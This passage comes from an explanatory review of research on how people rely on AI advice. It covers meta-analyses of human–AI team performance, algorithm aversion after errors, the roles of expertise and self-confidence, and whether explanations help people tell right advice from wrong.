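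Participants whose initial answer was wrong switched to the tool's correct advice 55% of the time on average with the balanced tool, but only 12% of the time with the unbalanced one. When the tool was wrong, they kept their own correct answers more often with the unbalanced tool (75% against 58%). Participants seem to have noticed a problem with the unbalanced tool and then discounted nearly all its advice, including the correct advice.

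The tool still influenced them. They chose dengue more often after advice from the unbalanced version, and over the trials their first answers, given before any advice, also shifted towards dengue. A person can apparently reject a tool's advice in individual cases and still let that advice shape their sense of what is common.

The study's set-up may explain part of the under-reliance. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, but many of the cases they judged were dengue, especially with the unbalanced tool. Someone who took the stated base rate seriously would have rejected correct dengue advice and been counted as under-relying.

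### When do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the main source on how well people and AI perform together. This meta-analysis, which Mishra and colleagues cite, covers 106 experiments. It includes only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, 74 qualified, and these provided 370 effect sizes. It measures effects in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples, and positive values favour the combination.

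| Combination compared with | Experiments or tasks | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of person and AI | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of person and AI | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of person and AI | Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of person and AI | Person better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
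| Better of person and AI | AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than alone, although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies with this result. On average, however, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Complementary performance, in which the combination beats both, does occur but was not typical in these experiments.

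Results differed between decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference is statistically significant, although the average gain for creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation work divides naturally because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. Only three experiments gave each side separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22) but far too uncertain to support a conclusion.

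The relative accuracy of people and the AI made an even larger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same procedure and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either alone.

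Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so this judgment largely determined the result. A rough calculation of how often people judged correctly assumes that each question has two possible answers, that person and AI make errors independently, and that the person keeps any answer they agree on. In the hotel task, they would disagree in about 48 of 100 cases, and the AI would be right in 33 of those. People would have to choose correctly in 69% of disagreements to match the AI's score, and the joint score of 69% implies that they did so in about 60%. In the bird task, they would disagree in about 36 of 100 cases. People would have to choose correctly in 61% of those to match their own unaided score, and the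 joint score of 90% implies that they did so in about 86%.

So the hotel reviewers had to meet a higher standard with less skill. The role of skill is still a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis compares different experiments and nobody assigned people to different skill levels. Learning may matter too, since people who never see the outcomes can hardly find out where an aid fails.

The type of participant did not significantly change the result, which gives some reason to think the pattern extends beyond crowdworkers, though it may not hold in every profession. Results varied enormously between experiments. Most experiments measured plain accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy somewhat, provided that person prevents rare but very serious errors.

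### What changes with stronger systems?

Most of the systems in the meta-analysis are older than the language models people use now. By the same rough calculation, a person who is right 75% of the time and works with an AI that is right 95% of the time would have to settle about 86% of disagreements correctly to match the AI. If AI keeps improving and people do not, more experiments should fall in the last row of the table, where the combination does worse than the AI alone.

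Research from 2025 suggests that people can still improve on an AI's accuracy if they review only the cases where it is least confident. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had an AI and a pool of online workers check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. The researchers ran the AI fifty times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed to measure its confidence. They kept the AI's verdict wherever confidence was above 0.62 and gave the remaining 280 sentences to the workers. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority verdict 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the workers could see the search results and quotations that the AI had found.

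This worked because people no longer had to decide when to trust the AI. Its confidence score was used to select the cases where they had an advantage, and they saw only those. The method works only if the score tracks the AI's accuracy and people make different errors from the AI. It also needs several people per sentence, which makes a gain of two to four percentage points fairly expensive. The right kind of help also changed over time. When the researchers repeated the test with more practised workers, who now scored 82.7% alone, the AI's evidence no longer improved their verdicts, and showing them its full reasoning, ratings and confidence made their verdicts worse.

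Simply pairing a person with a capable AI still often seems to bring no measurable gain. In *Can we reduce barriers to delivering AI's expected gains?*, Krass (2025) interviewed the economist Alex Moehring about two new working papers on why this happens.

Stronger systems could also weaken some of the preferences described earlier, if people can see how accurate the systems are. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (2026), human advice had more influence than AI advice when the advisers were equally reliable, but not when their accuracy differed. Participants gave more weight to their own information than to advice from either source. This does little harm when the person and the AI are about equally good, but more as the AI becomes better than the person.

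## How do a system's errors and a user's knowledge change reliance?

Anyone who uses a decision aid for long will see it make a mistake. Even an aid that is right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of erring at least once in its first ten cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰). How people respond depends partly on how they interpret the error and partly on what they know about the task, algorithms and themselves.

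### Choosing a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read details of past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each applicant's percentile rank for success among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data.

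Participants first went through a practice stage with 15 applicants. One group made their own forecasts and then saw the right answers, another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, and a third saw both sets of forecasts. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model was the better choice, since its practice forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' forecasts.

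In *An example data analysis*, Collins recounted the choices from the original data. *Reproducing the original findings* does the same for a larger experiment, in which 1,036 online participants forecast how American states rank by number of departing airline passengers. The model's average error in that experiment was about half the participants'.

| What participants saw first | Chose the model, admissions | Chose the model, airline passengers |
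|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

Seeing the model perform lowered the share of people who chose it by about 40 percentage points in the admissions task and about 14 in the airline task. The model outperformed people by more in the airline task, which may explain the smaller drop, though the payment rules also differed. Seeing their own errors did not make people less willing to use their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and even they were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

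In most of these experiments the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgment, so some people may have chosen it just because it was their own. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore ran a version in which 354 people chose between the model and another participant. Again, seeing the model's errors made people less likely to choose it, which is better evidence of algorithm aversion in the strict sense. In the admissions tasks, people had to use all ten of the model's forecasts or none and couldn't adjust them, so their choice was closer to adopting the model than to relying on a single piece of advice.

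### Why an error costs an algorithm more

Participants lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but mostly kept their confidence in themselves after seeing their own. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the admissions model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's errors. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

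Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much. The average bonuses imply that the admissions model's predictions were within five percentiles of the correct answer about 18% of the time, and the participants' about 14%. The control group guessed 47% for the model and 37% for themselves. People who had watched the model guessed 28% for it. Watching it made their beliefs much more accurate, but it also led them to make worse choices.

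Lower confidence in the model doesn't fully explain those choices either. After choosing, people who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated that the model came within five percentiles of the actual result 37% of the time, and that their own forecasts did so 32% of the time. Only 23% of them had chosen the model. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human.

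One possible reason people avoid a model after seeing it err is that they expect humans to improve. Participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect a model, unlike a person, to keep making the same errors. These questions were exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the belief causes the aversion.

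An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business describes later research by Dietvorst that suggests another reason. Participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people use human judgment by default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the human. This would explain why people in the admissions experiment rejected a model they rated above themselves.

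Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports a related proposal by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti that people put up with very bad human forecasts for a chance of a very good one. The 2015 results fit poorly with this idea, because every group in the large airline experiment thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast.

### Experience can also raise reliance

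Later researchers found a similar reaction when people could weigh advice case by case. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) reports that Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found that after a round of poor advice, people reduced the weight they gave an algorithm much more sharply than the weight they gave a human expert. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) found the same difference in financial forecasting.

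But Gill and colleagues also list six studies in which people relied on an algorithm more after seeing it predict accurately, including one by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019). The two sets of findings are compatible if people compare what they see with what they expected. The admissions model predicted better than its users but missed the five-percentile target more than 80% of the time, so it was bound to disappoint people who expected it to succeed nearly half the time. An algorithm that does better than expected should gain users. Dietvorst and colleagues mention the enthusiasm for the statistician Nate Silver's election model after it predicted all 50 states correctly in 2012.

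Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Gill and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues (2022) in which store managers kept their initial attitudes to an algorithm even after it produced good results. They also cite Lin, Kim and Tong (2022), who found that diabetes patients relied more on algorithmic advice after making their own mistakes.

### Do errors on easy tasks do more damage?

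Generative AI often fails on things people find easy and succeeds on things they find hard. Failures on easy tasks could be especially damaging, since someone who sees one may doubt everything else the system does. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions.

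Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on more diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

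The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be more than errors on hard ones did (p = 0.036). Easy errors may therefore affect people's attitudes to AI more than their use of it, although the evidence is thin. The main comparison averages all of a person's bids, so it cannot show whether people bid less only for the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong.

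Participants' bids were low and varied little with the error rate. Someone who cared only about average earnings, and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate it had shown, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, from the lowest error rate to the highest. Participants therefore undervalued the tool most when it worked best. They may have under-relied on it, but they also had to write the instructions themselves in the second stage, and some may have disliked the effort, doubted their ability or wanted to avoid the risk of losing money.

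A single absurd error can make people unwilling to keep using a system. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners in *AI, Take the Wheel*. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI player interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. Its human teammates immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

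### Learning from outcomes

Users who see the right answers can learn how often an aid is right, which helps them decide how much to rely on it overall and reduces what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They can also learn which cases the aid gets wrong, which reduces what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Recognising those cases takes more experience than learning how often the aid is right, and it requires some visible sign that distinguishes them.

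Gill and colleagues followed this process round by round in rock–paper–scissors. In the main part of their experiment, 88 students played 50 rounds against other students with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's choices. In each round, they picked a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation and could then switch. Always following it would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. But players rejected about half the recommendations that contradicted their own choice, and on average they scored almost exactly as well as their unaided opponents.

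Their reactions to wins and losses depended on whether they had taken the advice:

| Result of the round | Rejected advice in the next round, after accepting it | Rejected advice in the next round, after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21% | 55% |
| Draw | 28% | 56% |
| Loss | 33% | 39% |

Gill and colleagues found that when players rejected advice and drew, they kept rejecting it, as if they had won. When the advice had contradicted their own choice, players were more inclined to reject advice again after rejecting it and losing than after accepting it and drawing, unless they could see that the advice would have won. The study compared each player's behaviour across rounds, so the pattern isn't just a result of some players being more stubborn than others.

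In the game, good advice still lost nearly a third of the time, so a single round gave players almost no evidence of whether the algorithm was worth following. Players who changed course after each result were mostly reacting to luck. Over longer stretches, players did respond to the algorithm's record, tending to reject fewer recommendations if they had seen more good ones early on and more if they had seen more bad ones.

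Most experiments on people and AI give participants no chance to learn like this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session, no practice trials and 30 tasks. Only ten of the 74 papers gave participants the right answers in any condition, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

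People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants received feedback (g = 0.12, 95% interval −0.28 to 0.34), and slightly worse when they received none (g = −0.17, −0.37 to 0.00). The difference was clearer among studies that showed explanations (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without), but the 0.30 is based on only 24 effects. Berger and colleagues conclude that earlier research underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. This is plausible but not established, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, and those that offered it may have differed in other ways.

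The conversations in Jones and colleagues' study are more direct evidence, because participants followed the reliable assistant more than the unreliable one only when they saw the right answers. But each assistant was either always right or always wrong, so participants only had to learn which kind they had. The trivia players had a harder problem, because their partners were only sometimes right, but they improved too. Gor and colleagues report that inaccuracies on the questions teams discussed with their AI partners fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament. The teams were slower to decide when to silence a partner completely, and in 73% of cases they did so later than would have been best.

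The feedback auditors get on a model's errors is also selective. An auditor who investigates a flagged entry may discover that the warning was false, but if the model misses a fraudulent entry, nobody may ever look at it. An auditor who learns only from investigated entries will see many of the model's false alarms and few of its misses, and could come to trust its warnings too little and be too confident that unflagged entries are sound.

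### Expertise in the task

Experts have more reason to rely on their own judgment, and if they are better at the task, they should also be better at spotting bad advice. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants who were not tutors. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, which generally means that it praised effort rather than ability. In some conditions, they also saw verdicts from GPT-4, a language model, selected so that 80% were correct.

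| Share of wrong answers | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI got wrong, verdict hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Cases the AI got wrong, verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Cases the AI got right, verdict hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Cases the AI got right, verdict shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |

When participants saw only the AI's verdict, tutors over-relied less than non-tutors and under-relied more. Wrong verdicts raised error rates by about 22 percentage points for non-tutors and 14 for tutors, while correct verdicts lowered them by about 9 and 5. So tutors gave all advice less weight, with no sign that they were better at telling good advice from bad. Because the AI was usually right, this lowered their accuracy (70.3% against 74.2%, though this difference alone was not quite significant).

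The national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues behaved similarly, discounting advice from every source. But the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors without the AI, so the tutor experiment tests the effect of professional background rather than superior skill. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the non-tutors.

The trivia players were skilled, and they too under-relied on AI somewhat more than they over-relied on it. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of their opportunities and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. When one of a team's two AI partners agreed with the team's wrong first answer, under-reliance on the other partner rose to 64.5%, and strong teams were particularly prone to it. These figures are rough because there were only nine teams, but they suggest that a second opinion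 can make experts more stubborn if it repeats their mistake.

### Familiarity with algorithms and with this one

Users can have knowledge of the task, of how algorithms work, and of how well a particular algorithm performs. An investor, for example, might understand the stock market, understand prediction software in general, or know the past accuracy of one forecasting program. *Decoding algorithm appreciation* (Mahmud, Islam and colleagues, 2024) examined all three kinds of knowledge in an online experiment in which 327 people made predictions in written scenarios and could use an algorithm's advice.

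People who were more familiar with algorithms trusted them more, and those who trusted them more relied on them more. Familiarity with the task had no significant effect on trust. Giving people information about the algorithm's superior performance strengthened the link between familiarity with algorithms and trust. Such information may matter more to people who already understand what these systems do. But familiarity with algorithms was not assigned at random, so the link may exist because people who like technology both learn more about it and trust it more.

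The rock–paper–scissors players showed the same association in their behaviour. Those more familiar with algorithms rejected the algorithm's advice less often, but were more inclined to keep rejecting it after overruling the algorithm and winning. The association disappeared when the opponent was also an algorithm, so it may not apply to every use.

Studies seem to disagree about whether people rely on an algorithm more when they know it is accurate. Mahmud and colleagues report that Castelo and colleagues found people use an algorithm more when they know it performs well, but that Dietvorst and colleagues found people avoid one even after seeing it outperform a human. The difference may come partly from how people learn about its performance. People who are told that a model beats human experts hear only about its advantage, but those who watch it make a series of forecasts also see every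 miss. However people learn it, an overall accuracy rate can help them decide how much to rely on an algorithm, but not which of its recommendations to reject.

### Self-confidence and attitudes to AI

People who overestimate their own ability tend to rely too little on AI advice, which makes them less accurate. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found this in an experiment with 249 people, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of how AI affects people's judgment of their own competence.

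Confidence can also be useful. Koch cites a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those who were more confident in their own abilities reported thinking more critically about its output, while those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. This result and the one from He and colleagues may both hold if the effect of confidence depends on whether it is deserved. Koch also cites Ma and colleagues (2024), who found that people relied on AI more rationally when their confidence matched their accuracy.

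But AI can distort self-confidence. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues (2026), which Koch describes, people answered law school admission questions with a language model's help. In the first experiment, they scored about three points higher than a comparison standard but overestimated their scores by about four. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was no longer involved. An auditor who consults a system that expresses high confidence may therefore feel sure of a conclusion with little independent reason for it.

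People with a favourable attitude to AI can make worse judgements when its advice is poor. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or generated by AI. Each face came with guidance that participants believed was from either humans or AI, and the guidance was right half the time. Among people given the AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among people given the human guidance, trust in humans made no difference.

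Guidance that is right half the time on a yes/no question is no better than guessing, so anyone who follows it instead of their own better judgment loses accuracy. The result is consistent with AI enthusiasts relying on the guidance more. It doesn't show that they would do worse with accurate guidance, since relying on that more could help them.

### Who relies more, and who relies better?

Most of these traits predict how much people rely on an aid, but far fewer predict whether people can tell its right advice from its wrong advice.

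| Characteristic of the user | Amount of reliance | Telling right advice from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the task | Less among tutors and security professionals | No gain among tutors; a gain among chess experts who saw explanations |
| Familiarity with algorithms | More in two studies | Not tested |
| Knowledge of this aid's accuracy | More or less, depending on the record and how people learn of it | No help with individual cases by itself |
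| Self-confidence | Less when people overrate themselves | Better when confidence matches accuracy |
| Positive attitude to AI | Probably more | Worse judgments when the guidance was worthless |

The row on expertise is the most surprising, and the tutoring experiment suggests an explanation. Without seeing any advice, tutors were right in about 75% of the cases that the AI got right but only 48% of the cases that it got wrong. The tutors and the AI tended to fail on the same cases, so the tutors' training gave them little basis for catching the AI's errors. Experts should be most useful for checking an aid when they have information about a case that the aid lacks. For example, an auditor may have visited the client's warehouse and seen that the stock is missing.

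## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

Researchers have tested explanations more than almost any other feature of decision aids, and have found that on average they improve decisions very little. Designers add explanations to help users catch errors. For example, a loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" has little basis for judging whether the advice is right. If the screen also shows that the recommendation depends mainly on the applicant's debts, and the officer knows that the applicant repaid most of them last month, the officer can easily spot the mistake.

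### Five explanations of one loan decision

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of $10,000, and a model predicts that she will default. The bank could explain the prediction to its loan officer in several ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the officer might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The average applicant has a 20% risk of default. Her debts add 35 percentage points, her short time in her job adds 20 and her income takes off 5, which makes 70%. |
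| Counterfactual | The model would have recommended the loan if her debts had been $6,000 instead of $14,000. |
| Similar examples | Of the ten past borrowers most like her, seven defaulted. |
| Free text | She has heavy debts for her income and started her job only recently, so she may struggle to repay. |
| Confidence score | The model is 70% certain that she will default. |

Cau and Spano (2025), who compared several of these styles on loan applications, note that most research has focused on feature attribution. Many attribution methods change or remove an input and measure how far the prediction moves. SHAP, a popular method, averages the effect of each input over many combinations of the others. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, as in the table. These explanations simplify a complex model and can be incomplete or misleading.

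A language model can also write a free-text explanation that sounds sensible but had nothing to do with its prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore separates an explanation's faithfulness (whether it matches how the model reached its answer) from its plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) and its utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals). If the model had marked the applicant down for her postcode, the text in the table would be plausible but unfaithful.

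Explanations may help people spot bad advice, because the reasons given for it will look wrong. They may also make any advice more convincing, including bad advice. If explanations expose bad advice, people who see them should accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. If they make all advice more convincing, people should accept more of both. Accuracy alone cannot show which effect occurred.

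### A small average gain

The largest meta-analysis on this question is Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) It covers 27 articles on tasks in which people chose between set answers, and includes only experiments that gave different groups different kinds of support. It compares explained advice with no aid (4,589 participants) and, separately, with unexplained advice (7,706 participants). Effects are in Hedges' g, and positive values favour explained advice.

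| Explained advice compared with | Studies or conditions | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | All | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Unexplained advice | All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Unexplained advice | Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Unexplained advice | Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Unexplained advice | Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
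| Unexplained advice | Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Unexplained advice | High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The top row shows the combined benefit of the advice and the explanation. The second row shows only the gain from adding the explanation, which is tiny. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained advice would outscore a randomly chosen person with unexplained advice about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

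Even that estimate may be too high, because explanations seemed to improve on unexplained advice most in the studies that Haag rated as having the highest risk of bias. Risk of bias means flaws that could distort a study's result, such as not describing how people were assigned to groups or dropping participants afterwards. Without the highest-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The comparison with no aid does not show this pattern.

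The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49), so the table is not evidence that feature attribution works best. Haag suggests that a type may suit one task but not another. For example, counterfactuals might help someone explore how a model works but slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly.

Most of these experiments found that explanations add little. When Haag removed five unusual estimates, most of the inconsistency between studies disappeared and the average barely moved, from 0.09 to 0.10. Large effects that cancel each other out therefore seem to be only a minor reason the average is small.

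Haag's work extends *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which covered nine articles. The earlier study found almost the same effect of adding explanations (0.07), but its interval was much wider, from −0.15 to 0.30, because it had only 11 comparisons. It also counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, while Haag's "unexplained" advice sometimes came with one. Vaccaro and colleagues' broader meta-analysis also found that explanations made no significant difference.

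### More convincing, whether right or wrong

Haag could pool only accuracy results, so the small gain might come from people judging the advice better or just agreeing with it more often. Experiments that separate right advice from wrong advice mostly point to more agreement.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), whose law school questions came up earlier, also asked people whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The aid was about as accurate as the participants, which left plenty of room for each to make up for the other's mistakes. Some people saw only the aid's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations did not improve joint performance, but they made people more likely to accept the aid's answer whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had anticipated this problem and also tested a version that explained only the aid's top answer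 when its confidence was high, but explained its top two when its confidence was low. That did not improve joint performance either.

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because three-quarters of the advice was right, the explanations raised the odds of a right decision by about 16%, but there was no sign that they helped people recognise wrong advice.

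The same experiment tested another form of transparency, showing some participants the aid's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details. One might expect people to become more careful when the two verdicts conflicted. In fact, seeing a conflict changed nothing:

| The two verdicts | Right advice accepted, verdicts hidden | Right advice accepted, verdicts shown | Wrong advice rejected, verdicts hidden | Wrong advice rejected, verdicts shown |
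|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Conflict | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People reacted only to agreement between the verdicts, and it made them worse at catching errors. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no guide to the advice's accuracy. Outside the laboratory, agreement may be evidence of accuracy, but probably weaker evidence than it seems. Both verdicts came from the same language model, which can make the same mistake twice. If an auditor's software reaches the same conclusion from an invoice and from the matching payment, the two results may be less independent than they appear.

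Persuasive explanations can mislead even experienced people. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes research in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. Written explanations led them to wrongly reject more proposals than a recommendation alone did.

### Why an explanation might work both ways

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for attitudes that might account for these mixed results. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. About half also saw feature attributions. The model was 98% accurate in tests, so the researchers altered its inputs to make it right only half the time.

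Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these ratings related to the number of times people gave up a correct answer for wrong advice. At the same levels of perceived competence and responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these bad switches (a coefficient of −0.255). But they also tended to see the AI as more competent and more responsible, and both perceptions were associated with more bad switches (0.428 combined). Overall, people who found the AI more transparent therefore made slightly more bad switches (0.173).

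This is a plausible account of why explanations can both help and harm. A person who understands the AI's reasoning may see its mistakes, but may also feel they can leave the job to it. The evidence is weaker than the precise coefficients suggest, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI. Seeing an explanation correlated only weakly with bad switches (0.105), which could be chance in a sample of 200. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what correlates with feeling informed than about the effect of explanations.

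### What it costs to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they gain by it. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

In their model, a person can accept the advice, do the task alone or use the explanation to check the advice. The value of each option is its expected reward minus the cost of the effort:

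value = chance of a right answer × reward − cost of effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, in which an AI suggested the exit and an explanation could show the route. In an invented example, a right answer earns 20 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer takes no effort and is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 cents on average. Solving the maze always gives the right answer, but the effort feels like losing 2 cents on an easy maze and 10 on a hard one. Checking a clearly drawn route also always gives the right answer, and the effort feels like losing 2 cents, compared with 6 for working through a confusing explanation.

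| Situation | Accept | Solve alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, clear explanation | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Hard maze, clear explanation | 16 | 10 | 18 |
| Hard maze, confusing explanation | 16 | 10 | 14 |
| Hard maze, no explanation, reward of 60 cents | 48 | 50 | – |
| Hard maze, clear explanation, AI right 95% of the time | 19 | 10 | 18 |

On the easy maze, people would find the right exit anyway, so the explanation makes no difference. On the hard maze, people do best to check the AI's suggestion if the explanation is clear, and to accept it without checking if the explanation is confusing. A large enough reward makes it worthwhile for people to solve even the hard maze themselves.

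Across five studies with 731 participants, people behaved broadly as the model predicts. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use, and people also over-relied less when they were paid more for accuracy. Many experiments may therefore have found no benefit because checking their explanations was as hard as doing the task. For example, an argument for the wrong answer to a law school question can sound convincing, and finding its flaw takes about as much work as answering the question. A suggested route through a maze is easier to check, because people can see whether it runs into a wall.

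The last row of the table follows from the same formula, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on human checks as systems improve. When the AI is right 95% of the time, even a very easy check isn't worth the effort to someone who earns the same small reward for every answer. Professionals have more to lose from a single error, but only if they expect someone to discover it.

The model also assumes that people know roughly how accurate the aid is and choose sensibly. Someone who overestimates the aid's accuracy will check its advice too little, even when the explanation is clear. Making people answer before they see the advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing, addresses that problem without depending on the explanation.

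### Evidence and explanation in fact-checking

An aid can also let people read the evidence itself. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

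All three groups saw the AI's verdict and a certainty score. One group also read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, for instance because the documents conflicted, and the third got no explanation. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither figure differed significantly between the groups. In some earlier experiments, explanations had made people more gullible. They didn't here, but they also didn't help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

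People said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. Participants given no explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than the two groups given one (55% and 57%). This suggests that some people read the explanation instead of the documents. Doing so may save time when the explanation is a fair summary, but anyone who reads only the explanation will miss whatever it leaves out.

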